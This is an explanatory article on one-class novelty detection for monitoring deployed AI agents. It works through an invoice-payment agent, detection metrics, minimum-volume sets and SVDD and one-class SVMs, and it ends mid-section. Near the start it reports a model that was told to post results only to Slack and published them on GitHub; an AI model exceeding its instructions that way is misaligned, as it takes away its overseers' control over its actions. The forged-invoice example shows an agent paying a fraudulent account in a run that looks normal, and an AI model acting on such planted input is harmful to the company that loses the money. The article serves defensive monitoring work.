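# One-class novelty detection for monitoring the behaviour of deployed AI agents

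## What a one-class monitor does

A one-class novelty detector is a statistical model that learns only from examples of normal behaviour. It estimates the region those examples occupy and flags any new case that falls outside it. Engineers have used such detectors for decades to monitor motors and other machines, and researchers now apply them to AI agents.

An *agent* is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that works on a task by taking actions. A *step* is a single action, such as a call to a software tool, with its arguments and result. A *run*, which many papers call a trajectory, is the ordered sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes a run as $\tau = (Q, a_1, s_1, a_2, \dots, a_T)$, where $Q$ is the request, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of the environment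 after that action. A *monitor* is a separate process that takes in steps or whole runs and decides whether to raise an alarm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the kind of behaviour a monitor is meant to catch. During an internal evaluation, a model was told to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service, but it published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it after adding a monitor that reviews the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve.

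### The invoice agent

Suppose a company gives an agent four tools (read email, look up vendor, create payment, send email) and the job of paying its invoices.

On an ordinary day, a supplier called Harlow Paper emails an invoice for £1,240. In four steps, the agent reads the email, looks up Harlow Paper's bank account in the vendor register, creates a payment of £1,240 to that account and emails a confirmation. The company's log holds thousands of runs like this one.

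A supplier that has just absorbed two others sends a single email containing three invoices. The agent reads the email, looks up three vendors, creates three payments and sends one confirmation. Nothing is wrong with this eight-step run, called the three-branch run here, but its pattern has never appeared in the log before.

In the forged-invoice run, someone posing as Harlow Paper emails an invoice for £1,180 that gives a different bank account. The agent reads the email, looks up the vendor, pays the account named in the email and sends a confirmation. The company loses £1,180, but the run has the usual four steps in the usual order, a known vendor and an unremarkable amount. The only sign of harm is a mismatch between two steps, because the account paid is not the one the look-up returned.

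### From a log to an alarm

Building a one-class monitor starts with deciding which runs count as normal and collecting them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses deployment runs whose later outcomes show that they succeeded. For the invoice agent, these might be, say, 5,000 runs whose payments the accounts department has since reconciled.

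Next the operator turns each run into a list of numbers and fits a region to the normal runs. A very crude version uses two numbers, the count of steps and the total paid. The operator computes the average and typical spread of each over the normal runs, then scores any run by how many spreads it lies from the average. That distance is the *novelty score*, and it grows as a run looks less like the training data. More careful methods look for the smallest region that holds a stated share of the normal data (a minimum-volume set), but they also produce a score.

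The third stage turns the score into a decision. The operator keeps 1,000 of the 5,000 runs out of the fitting as a *calibration set*, scores them, and picks the threshold that only 50 of them exceed. About 5% of future normal runs should then raise an alarm, if future runs resemble past ones. The calibration runs must be separate because runs used in the fitting tend to score lower than new ones. Naagarajan and Streif had only 64 successful runs in their main test, too few to set any aside, so they scored each one against a region built from the others. They set the threshold so that 10% of successful runs would exceed it.

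In the last stage, the monitor scores new behaviour as it arrives. On the two crude numbers, the ordinary run sits near the middle of the region. The three-branch run, with twice the usual steps, probably lands outside and raises an alarm. The forged-invoice run scores as low as any honest one. If the operator adds a third number that records whether the paid account matches the register, the forged run stands out, because the account and the register almost always match in the normal runs. The fitting and the threshold have not changed, so the different result comes from what the operator chose to measure before seeing any forgery.

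### Outliers, anomalies, novelties and harm

An alarm means that a run is unlike the training data. Statisticians have several words for this and use them inconsistently. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates one way to distinguish them, with cats as the normal class. A dog is an *anomaly* because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an *outlier*, an improbable draw from the right distribution. A new breed of cat is a *novelty*, and the model of what is normal has to change to include it.

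The same three cases arise with the invoice agent. A genuine £90,000 bill for a new roof, which comes once in a decade, is an outlier. The first invoice in yen, after the company starts to buy from Japan, is a novelty, since hundreds more will follow. If a fault in the look-up tool makes the agent query the same vendor 400 times, that run is an anomaly. Ruff and colleagues draw these distinctions but then call all three anomalies, because the methods for finding them are essentially the same. A novelty score does not distinguish between them either.

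*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the terms differently. It uses "novelty detection" when the training data are entirely normal and "anomaly detection" when they may include some abnormal examples. This matters for anyone training on logs. If the agent paid a forged invoice in one of the 5,000 reconciled runs and nobody noticed, the operator is doing anomaly detection in this sense, even if the software is labelled as novelty detection.

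*Out-of-distribution*, the broadest of the terms, describes data from any distribution other than the one that produced the training data. If the invoice detector were moved to a hospital, where suppliers, amounts and habits all differ, every run would be out-of-distribution, even though none of them would necessarily be suspicious.

*Harmful* is a different kind of term, because it describes what a run does to someone. On crude measurements, the forged-invoice run is entirely typical although it is harmful, and the three-branch run is unusual although it is harmless. A one-class monitor is therefore useful against harm only to the extent that harmful runs also look unusual in the measurements it uses. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between deployments.

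### Counting alarms

Suppose the company runs its monitor over 1,000 runs and afterwards an auditor works out which ones were truly anomalous.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Normal runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal runs that raise an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. *Recall* is the share of anomalous runs that raise an alarm, 15 of 20, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that come from anomalous runs, 15 of 64, or about 23%. Roughly three in four flagged runs are normal, despite the 5% false-positive rate, because normal runs outnumber anomalous ones by 49 to 1.

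All these figures depend on how the auditor labelled the runs. In the table, "anomalous" means something was actually wrong, so the three-branch run counts as normal and its alarm as false. If the auditor had labelled that run anomalous because nothing in the log resembled it, the same detector would have had higher precision.

The three rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises both recall and the false-positive rate. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pairing each of the 20 anomalous runs with each of the 980 normal ones gives 19,600 pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the anomalous run has the higher score, with each tie counting as half a pair. A count of 17,640 gives an AUROC of 0.90, and a detector that scores at random gets 0.5. AUROC does not account for how rare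 anomalies are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce a review queue that is mostly false alarms.

The word "positive" can mislead readers of the older literature. *One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) uses it for the normal class, so a "false positive" there is an anomaly that the detector accepts. The paper also points out that normal data alone can be used to estimate how many normal cases a detector will reject, but not how many anomalies it will accept. An operator can therefore estimate both entries in the bottom row of the table, "normal", before deployment, but needs examples of things going wrong to estimate the row above.

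### Why train on normal runs alone

Harmful examples are usually left out of training because hardly any exist. Khan and Madden give the example of a machine on a factory floor. Measurements of normal operation cost almost nothing to gather, but most of the possible faults have never occurred, and waiting for them would be expensive and perhaps dangerous. Agents present much the same problem. Successful runs accumulate through ordinary use, as Yeh and colleagues note, but marking which step of a failed run went wrong takes costly expert work, and experts can reasonably disagree.

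A second reason for using a one-class monitor applies even when a fair number of bad examples are available. Ruff and colleagues observe that labelled anomalies, where they exist, are usually too few to represent all the ways of being anomalous. For example, a company may have records of twelve forged invoices, but the next incident may not involve an invoice.

Another reason is that an ordinary two-class classifier divides the whole space into unbounded regions, one for each class. Khan and Madden give the example of a classifier trained to separate fruit from vegetables, which has to label a cat as one or the other. Moya's *One-class classifier networks for target recognition applications* attributes the failure of many neural networks at this task to their open decision boundaries. A one-class detector needs a closed boundary that surrounds the normal examples.

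Khan and Madden find the term "single-class classification" as early as 1975, in a paper by Minter about classifiers that need labelled examples only from the class of interest. They credit "one-class classification" to Moya and colleagues in 1993, though many later writers cite Moya and Hush's 1996 paper, *Network Constraints and Multiobjective Optimization for One-Class Classification*, instead. Moya and Hush's network learned closed, ellipsoid-shaped boundaries from target examples alone. It was trained both to classify those examples correctly and to keep the boundary small, because a boundary around the entire space would also classify every training example correctly.

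Some early applications were in machine monitoring. *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction* (Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues, 1995) describes a neural network trained to reproduce its input, the spectrum of a healthy motor. In laboratory tests, the network reproduced healthy spectra with little error and those of a faulty motor with more. This error served as the novelty score, and training required no data from faulty motors.

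The drawback, Khan and Madden note, is that with examples from only one side of the boundary, it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction and which features to measure. The invoice agent example has already shown the difficulty of choosing features.

### Classifiers and language-model judges

An operator who has labelled bad runs can train a *supervised* classifier on both normal and bad runs. *OpenClawBench* (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 9,809 labelled agent runs to classify each run as normal or as one of five named faults, such as ignoring an error. On 2,646 test runs, it outperformed GPT-5.4, a much more general model that had not been trained for the task, regardless of which agent had produced the runs. Labels can therefore be very useful, but this classifier must put every run into one of its six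 categories, even a run that goes wrong in some other way. Test runs from the same benchmark give little indication of how often that would happen in use.

*TrajAD* (2026) makes up for the shortage of bad runs by perturbing good runs and then completing them from the altered point. This can produce any number of examples, but the classifier learns the faults its designers thought to insert. Labels also sometimes add very little. When Naagarajan and Streif combined three warning signals into one score, using failure labels to tune the weights gave an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.859 for equal weights and no labels.

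The other common alternative is to ask a language model whether the run went well. This needs no training data, and unlike a distance measure, a language model can take meaning into account. A good judge might read the three invoices in the three-branch run and see why there were three payments. The evidence so far is less encouraging. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge 660 customer-service runs, and it called 99% of them failures, when 596 (90%) had failed. On a fairer test, which ranks the runs by the probability the judge gave to failure, it reached an AUROC of 0.433, no better than chance. A one-class detector that measured distances between the agent's internal activations reached 0.787 on the same runs.

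The gap is limited evidence because it comes from a single prompt and a mid-sized model. The failures were mostly cases of an agent giving up early, and no attacker was involved. Success also depended on the final state of a database, which the transcript may not reveal. However, Naagarajan and Streif cite a broader study by Advani, in which none of the combinations of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65 on a related benchmark.

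The two approaches differ more clearly in speed. Yeh and colleagues trained a one-class model on 100 successful runs and used it to find the faulty steps in runs already known to have failed. It ran 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that prompt a language model, and was more accurate. That speed matters to a company with thousands of runs a day, and it suggests using the two together. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe how Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on what the check flagged. A one-class detector could do the light check. The three-branch run would then go to a judge or a clerk, who could clear it in a minute. The forged-invoice run would reach them only if someone had thought to compare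 the two account numbers.

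## What "the normal region" means

Infinitely many regions hold 95% of an agent's normal runs, and most of them would make useless detectors. To narrow the choice, suppose the operator turns each run into one or more numbers, and normal runs then follow a probability distribution $P$ with a density $h$. The density at a point is the probability per unit of volume around it, where "volume" means length if each run is one number, area if it is two, and so on.

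- The *support* of $P$ is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability.
- The *density level set* at level $\rho$ is the set of points where the density exceeds $\rho$, written $\{x : h(x) > \rho\}$.
- The *minimum-volume set* of mass $1-\alpha$ is the smallest set that contains at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the probability:

$$G^*_{\alpha} = \arg\min_G \{\mu(G) : P(G) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

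Here $\mu(G)$ is the volume of $G$, and $\alpha$ is the share of normal runs that the operator is prepared to flag by mistake.

The smallest set of a given mass can be built by starting with the densest points, which add the most probability per unit of volume, and adding less dense ones until the set holds enough. The result is a level set. Minimum-volume sets and level sets coincide, apart from differences of zero volume, exactly when the density has no plateau at the level where the filling stops (Scott and Nowak, 2006, *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*). Payments spread evenly between £0 and £100 would have such a plateau. Any collection of amounts with a total length of £95 would then be a minimum-volume set of mass 95%, but the only level sets would be the whole range and the empty set.

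An operator will usually find it easier to specify a probability mass than a density level. "Flag 5% of normal runs" is a workable instruction, and the minimum-volume set it defines stays the same when the units change. A fixed density level gives a different region after a change of units, because a density of 0.001 per pound becomes 0.00001 per penny.

### Why not use the whole support?

The support is the region where normal runs can occur, and it corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. A drawback of using it as the target is that any estimate of it must include every training example, however odd. If the £90,000 roof bill is in the log and the region is a single interval, every payment up to £90,000 counts as normal.

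The other defect, which remains even with unlimited clean data, is that the support can be the whole space. A Gaussian (the bell curve) has a positive density everywhere, so a detector built on its support would never raise an alarm. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, note that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to any data has the same effect.

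Leaving out a small share of the probability deals with both problems. An algorithm that has to cover only 95% of the data must work whatever the other 5% contains. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a form of robustness to outliers and contamination. It helps with scattered outliers, but a tight cluster of bad runs has a high density and could still end up inside the region.

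### An example with two clusters

Suppose the invoice agent pays bills in two batches, one around 8:00 and one around 16:00, and that the times within each batch follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour. Measured in hours from noon, payment times follow an equal mixture of $N(-4,1)$ and $N(4,1)$, with density

$$h(x) = \tfrac12\varphi(x+4) + \tfrac12\varphi(x-4),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve. The clusters barely overlap, so the 95% minimum-volume set takes the middle 95% of each, 1.96 hours either side of its centre. It accepts payments from 6:02 to 9:58 and from 14:02 to 17:58, a total of about 7.8 hours.

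The central interval, a more obvious choice, also contains 95% of normal payments. It cuts 2.5% of them from each end of the day and runs from 6:21 to 17:39, about 11.3 hours. It accepts a payment at noon, although only about one normal payment in 740 falls within an hour of noon. The density at noon is 0.00013, over 200 times lower than the 0.029 at the edge of the minimum-volume set. The central interval also rejects a payment at 17:50, a fairly ordinary time for the afternoon batch.

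The crude score, which counts how many spreads a payment time is from the average, does even worse at noon. Noon is the average payment time, so a payment then gets the lowest possible novelty score.

### Low density relative to what?

Density is probability per unit of volume, so "low density" has no meaning until someone decides how to measure volume. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes that decision explicit. It defines $h$ as the density of the normal data relative to a *reference measure* $\mu$, a known distribution that the user chooses. The user's choices of $\mu$ and the density threshold $\rho$ together define what counts as an anomaly. Many standard methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take $\mu$ to be uniform.

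Steinwart and colleagues then turn the search for the region into an ordinary classification problem. Take a pool of points in which a share $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ are real normal examples and the rest are artificial points sampled from $\mu$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point at $x$ is real is

$$\Pr(\text{real} \mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}.$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > (1-s)/s = \rho$. The best possible classifier for separating real points from artificial ones therefore accepts exactly the level set.

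For the payment times, let $\mu$ be uniform over the 24 hours of the day. The density at the edge of the minimum-volume set, 0.029 per hour, is 0.70 times the uniform density of 1/24. Setting $\rho = 0.70$ gives a pool with about 59% real payments and 41% artificial ones. The classifier should output "real" where real payments outnumber artificial ones, which is in the two intervals found above. The artificial payments serve only to measure how much of the day a region covers, and are not examples of fraud.

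Practitioners had long added artificial anomalies to their training data as a rule of thumb, and this result justifies the practice when they sample and weight the points correctly. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) also uses artificial anomalies, to learn a region with a chosen probability mass.

The classification view also makes it possible to compare detectors without labelled anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues know of no way to estimate from normal data how far a fitted region departs from the true level set, and doubt that one exists. The classification error is easy to estimate, however, and it depends on only two quantities:

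$$R = \frac{\text{alarm rate on normal data} + \rho \times \text{volume}}{1+\rho},$$

where the volume is the share of $\mu$ inside the region. Both regions in the example have an alarm rate of 5%, but the minimum-volume set covers 33% of the day and the central interval 47%, so the minimum-volume set is better.

Steinwart and colleagues tried this on outgoing network traffic from one working computer, recorded over 16 months and summarised as 11,664 hourly points with twelve features each. A mixture of Gaussians and a classifier trained against artificial points both had much lower error, relative to a uniform $\mu$, than a single Gaussian or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary without any reference measure. They concede that scoring the one-class SVM against a measure it never uses may be unfair. The error reflects how tightly each method enclosed normal traffic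 and does not directly measure how many intrusions it would catch.

### When the region is the best possible test

A tight region is useful for catching anomalies if the anomalies are distributed like $\mu$. Scott and Nowak state this in terms of hypothesis testing. If $\mu$ is a probability distribution, the minimum-volume set of mass $1-\alpha$ is the acceptance region of the most powerful test of "this point came from $P$" against "this point came from $\mu$" at false-positive rate $\alpha$. This means that no other detector with the same false-positive rate has higher recall on anomalies drawn from $\mu$.

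This follows from the 5% limit on false alarms. Rejecting a point adds to the probability rejected under both $P$ and $\mu$, but only the probability under $P$ counts towards the limit. The best points to reject are therefore those with the most probability under $\mu$ relative to $P$, which are those where $h$ is lowest. If faulty payments occur at random times of day, the minimum-volume set catches 67% of them and the central interval 53%.

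If the anomalies follow a distribution other than $\mu$, the guarantee no longer applies. Steinwart and colleagues discuss this for network intrusion, where the aim is to separate attacks from ordinary traffic and $\mu$ is a guess at how attacks are distributed. A detector can then find the level set almost perfectly and still detect attacks poorly. Anomaly detectors are commonly compared by their scores on such hidden classification tasks, and Steinwart and colleagues warn that these scores partly measure how well the guess happened to suit the task.

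### Pounds or log-pounds?

Le Lan and Dinh press the point further. Suppose an operator has unlimited data and knows the density of normal runs exactly. They argue that the verdict on a run should then be the same however the operator writes the run down, provided the rewriting loses no information. Detectors based on density fail this requirement. When an invertible function $f$ re-expresses a single number $x$, its density changes to

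$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

For example, suppose the natural logarithm of payment amounts follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of £1,000, with a standard deviation of 1. On the log scale, £100 and £10,000 are equally far from the centre, so they have the same density. But in pounds, £100 has 100 times the density of £10,000, because the log scale squeezes large amounts together.

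The 95% regions also differ. The shortest region runs from £141 to about £7,100 on the log scale, and from £26 to about £5,190 in pounds. A £50 payment therefore raises an alarm only on the log scale, and a £6,000 payment only in pounds, even though both detectors use the exact distribution and flag 5% of normal payments.

A third operator might replace each amount with its percentile rank. Every payment then has the same density.

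Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. For any positive density on a convex space, and any continuous score bounded above zero, some invertible change of coordinates makes the new density equal to the score at every point. A change of coordinates can therefore completely reverse the ranking of normal and abnormal points. This remains a problem even if the overall shape of the distribution is fixed in advance. In two or more dimensions, for any normal point and any anomalous point, some change of coordinates swaps their densities while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged.

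Default coordinates can mislead a density-based detector even though, as Le Lan and Dinh accept, nobody chooses them for that purpose. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies. But density depends on volume as well as frequency, and the black pixels occupy 1,000 times more of the colour space than the white ones, so the two have equal density. The detector therefore flags only the dark grey pixels.

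The argument uses continuous measurements and does not carry over directly to discrete ones, such as which tool an agent called. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories creates a similar problem for discrete measurements. If a log records every email as "send email", a message to a stranger appears as common as one to a supplier.

### The empty centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian

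With many measurements, samples from a Gaussian almost never fall near its densest point. For example, if 1,000 independent measurements each follow a standard bell curve, the densest point is the origin, where every measurement is exactly average. The density there is about $e^{500}$ times the density at a typical sample. Yet almost every sample lies at a distance close to $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the origin, because up to about that distance, the amount of space at each distance grows faster than the density falls.

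The 95% minimum-volume set is a ball of radius about 32.8, including its empty centre. Removing a core of radius 20 would reduce the volume by about one part in $10^{215}$, so minimising volume gives practically no reason to exclude it. A run that was perfectly average on 1,000 separate measurements would be very strange, but this detector would give it the lowest novelty score.

Le Lan and Dinh discuss a remedy by Nalisnick and colleagues, which excludes the origin by accepting only points whose log-density is close to the average for normal data. But this remedy still depends on the coordinates, and the same constructions defeat it. Describing each point by its distance from the centre and its direction also solves the problem for this Gaussian, since the density then peaks near the distance where samples lie. However, choosing those coordinates requires knowing that distance is the relevant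 quantity.

### Putting prior knowledge into the region

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection needs explicit prior knowledge. One way to supply it is to score points by the ratio of the normal density to a background density, which describes how anomalies might be distributed. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The operator has to choose the background, which Steinwart and colleagues call the reference measure.

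The two payment detectors then don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about anomalies. A uniform measure in pounds implies that an anomalous payment is as likely to fall between £1,000 and £2,000 as between £8,000 and £9,000. A uniform measure on the log scale implies that it is as likely to fall between £100 and £1,000 as between £1,000 and £10,000. Judging which is closer to the truth requires knowledge of how payments go wrong, which records of normal payments don't provide.

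The objection therefore shows that normal data alone do not determine what is anomalous. It does not affect the optimality result, which is stated for a given $\mu$. In practice, much of the prior knowledge enters through the choice of features.

### Learning the region from a finite sample

So far we have assumed that the distribution $P$ is known exactly, but an operator has only a log. One approach is to estimate the whole density and keep the region where it exceeds a threshold. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, object that this solves a harder problem than necessary and scales badly with the number of dimensions. The alternative is to search directly for a small set that contains enough of the sample. The search must be restricted to certain candidate sets, because otherwise the smallest set containing 95% of the training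 points is just those points, which have zero volume.

Scott and Nowak gave the first guarantees for this direct approach that hold at a finite sample size. Their rule takes a class $\mathcal{G}$ of candidate sets and picks the one with the least volume among those that contain at least a share $1-\alpha-\phi$ of the $n$ training points. The tolerance $\phi$ allows for sampling error. For a finite class it is

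$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{G}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen set has a true mass of at least $1-\alpha-2\phi$ and is no larger in volume than the best candidate with true mass $1-\alpha$. This holds for every distribution $P$, provided the training points are drawn independently from it.

Suppose the operator divides the day into 24 one-hour cells and allows any combination of cells, which gives $2^{24}$ candidate regions. With 4,000 payments, a target of 95% and $\delta = 0.05$, the tolerance is about 0.05, so the guaranteed mass is about 85%. With 400,000 payments, the guaranteed mass rises to 94%.

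The guarantee weakens quickly as the operator adds measurements. If the operator also divides the amount into 24 bands, there are 576 cells, and 4,000 payments guarantee a mass of only about 50%. With a third measurement divided into 24 bands, the same payments guarantee nothing.

These are worst-case figures, and real performance is usually better. In experiments with decision trees, Scott and Nowak had to shrink one theoretical penalty to a hundredth of its size to get meaningful results. Their best estimate from 10,000 points in a two-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians was almost identical to the true 90% set.

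The rule also tends to choose regions that are too small, because it puts all the sampling error into the mass. Scott and Nowak therefore let the user shift some of the error into the volume. If the user shifts all of it, the training share must exceed the target by $\phi$, and the true mass then reaches the target with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the one-hour cells and 400,000 payments, the region must then cover about 95.5% of the sample. In their histogram tests, dividing the error between mass and volume gave a lower total error than leaving it all in the mass.

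Given enough data, the method finds the right volume and mass for any distribution, as long as the list of candidates grows slowly enough with the sample size $n$. For regions with reasonably smooth boundaries, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of measurements. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data with two measurements and about a thousand times as much with ten. When the density varies along only $d'$ of the measurements, Scott and Nowak's tree-based version achieves roughly $n^{-1/d'}$, even if the user doesn't specify which ones.

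The normal region can also be hard to compute. Finding the smallest ball that encloses all of a set of points is tractable, but finding the smallest ball that encloses a given share of them is harder because the algorithm must also choose which points to leave out. Gao and colleagues note that this second problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Their own algorithm returns an ellipsoid instead of a ball, which lets it get closer to the best ball's volume than earlier efficient methods.

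In high dimensions, even the volume of a fitted region is difficult to check. The usual method scatters points uniformly over a box around the data and counts how many fall inside the region, but almost none do. Training a classifier to separate real data from artificial points has a related problem, because the artificial points lie so far from the real data that many poor boundaries separate the two perfectly. Thomas and colleagues recommend limiting such measures to about ten dimensions.

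## Drawing the boundary with one-class SVMs and support vector data description

Support vector data description (SVDD) and the one-class support vector machine (SVM), two closely related methods from around 1999, look for the normal region directly, without first estimating a density. SVDD fits a small ball around the normal examples, while the one-class SVM separates them from the origin with a flat surface. Replacing coordinates with a measure of similarity, called a kernel, lets both methods draw curved boundaries, which seem better suited to an agent's runs because these rarely form a neat ball. With the most common kernel, the two methods draw the same boundary. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) describes such methods as attractive because they learn an explicit boundary without strong assumptions about the distribution.

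### The smallest soft ball

A ball that had to contain every normal example would stretch to reach the oddest one. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, make the ball robust to outliers by letting some examples fall outside it at a price. For training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the problem is to find a centre $c$ and a radius $R$ that solve

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i - c\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

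The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds $R^2$, and it is zero for points inside the ball. The user chooses $\nu$, a number between 0 and 1, which sets how heavily the objective penalises points left outside. If the ball grows around a fixed centre, each extra unit of $R^2$ adds 1 to the objective and subtracts $1/(\nu n)$ for every point still outside. Growing the ball therefore lowers the objective as long as more than $\nu n$ points are outside. With 4,000 runs and $\nu = 0.05$, the best ball leaves out at most 200.

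To solve the problem, attach a multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to each distance constraint and another, $\beta_i \ge 0$, to each constraint $\xi_i \ge 0$. This gives the Lagrangian

$$L = R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i - \sum_i \alpha_i\left(R^2 + \xi_i - \|x_i - c\|^2\right) - \sum_i \beta_i \xi_i.$$

(The weights $\alpha_i$ have nothing to do with the false-alarm share $\alpha$ of the previous section.) At the solution, the derivatives with respect to $R^2$, $c$ and $\xi_i$ are all zero, which gives three conditions:

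$$\sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{\nu n} - \beta_i.$$

The centre is thus a weighted average of the training points, and no weight can exceed a cap of $1/(\nu n)$. Substituting the conditions back into $L$ leaves the *dual* problem, which involves only the weights:

$$\max_\alpha\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, x_i \cdot x_i - \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, x_i \cdot x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

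This objective is the variance of the weighted points, so the weights go to points that are as spread out as the cap allows. A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality, so a point's weight depends on where the point lies:

- A point inside the ball has weight 0.
- A point on the boundary can have any weight from 0 to the cap.
- A point outside has positive slack, so $\beta_i = 0$ and its weight equals the cap.

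Points with positive weight are called *support vectors*, and they alone determine the centre.

### Five payments by hand

Suppose the invoice agent paid five invoices 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 days after they arrived. With $\nu = 0.5$, the cap is $1/(0.5 \times 5) = 0.4$. To maximise the variance, put the full 0.4 on each of the two extremes, 0 and 10. That leaves 0.2 to place. Putting it on 1, 2 or 3 gives a variance of 22.56, 21.44 or 20.64, so it goes on 1. The centre is

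$$c = 0.4 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4.2.$$

The weight on 1 is strictly between 0 and the cap, so this point is on the boundary and the radius is $4.2 - 1 = 3.2$.

| Delay (days) | Weight | Distance from centre | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | outside |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | on the boundary |
| 2 | 0 | 2.2 | inside |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | inside |
| 10 | 0.4 | 5.8 | outside |

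The ball is the interval from 1.0 to 7.4 days. It rejects same-day payment, which is at the edge of a tight group of four, and accepts the empty stretch between 3 and 7.4 days.

The interval from 0 to 3 scores worse on the stated objective, although it looks like a better answer. Its squared radius is 2.25, and the point at 10 has a slack of $8.5^2 - 1.5^2 = 70$, so the total is $2.25 + 0.4 \times 70 = 30.25$, compared with 22.56 for the chosen ball. Slack grows with the square of distance, so the method moves the whole ball towards a distant outlier even when it excludes that outlier. If the last invoice had taken 100 days instead of 10, the accepted interval would have run from 1 to 79.4 days.

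### Replacing coordinates with similarities

The dual problem uses the training points only through the products $x_i \cdot x_j$. A *kernel* $k(x, y)$ is a function that replaces this product and measures how similar two points are. Cuturi (2009) explains in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* that a kernel method turns $n$ data points into an $n \times n$ table of similarities and then works from the table alone. Kernels also exist for text strings and graphs, so the points don't have to be lists of numbers.

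Not every measure of similarity will do. A kernel must be *positive definite*, which means that for any points and any real coefficients $c_i$,

$$\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i, x_j) \ge 0.$$

This condition makes the optimisation problem convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. It also guarantees that there is a *feature map* $\Phi$ into another space where the kernel is an inner product, $k(x, y) = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(y) \rangle$.

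For example, $k(x, y) = xy + x^2y^2$ is the product of the pairs $(x, x^2)$ and $(y, y^2)$. It places each payment delay on a curve in a plane. The delays for which $x^2 - 3x \le 0$ lie on one side of a straight line in that plane, and on the original scale they form the interval from 0 to 3. A flat boundary in the new space can thus be a closed boundary in the old one. The algorithm never needs to compute $\Phi$, only $k$. (Deep SVDD, described in the next section, trains a neural network to supply the map instead.)

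The usual choice for novelty detection is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the *width* $\sigma$ sets the distance over which similarity fades. Identical points have a similarity of 1. With a width of 2.5 days, delays of 0 and 1 have a similarity of 0.92, delays of 0 and 3 a similarity of 0.49, and delays of 3 and 10 a similarity of 0.02.

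### Separating the data from the origin

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues introduced the one-class SVM in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, a paper for a 1999 conference, and Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) gave a journal account in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. The idea builds on an algorithm that Vapnik and Lerner published in 1963, which separated unlabelled points from the origin with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in any number of dimensions. That algorithm could draw only flat boundaries and had no way to deal with outliers. Schölkopf and colleagues suspect that these two shortcomings stopped research in this direction for more than three decades. They removed the first with a kernel and the second with slack:

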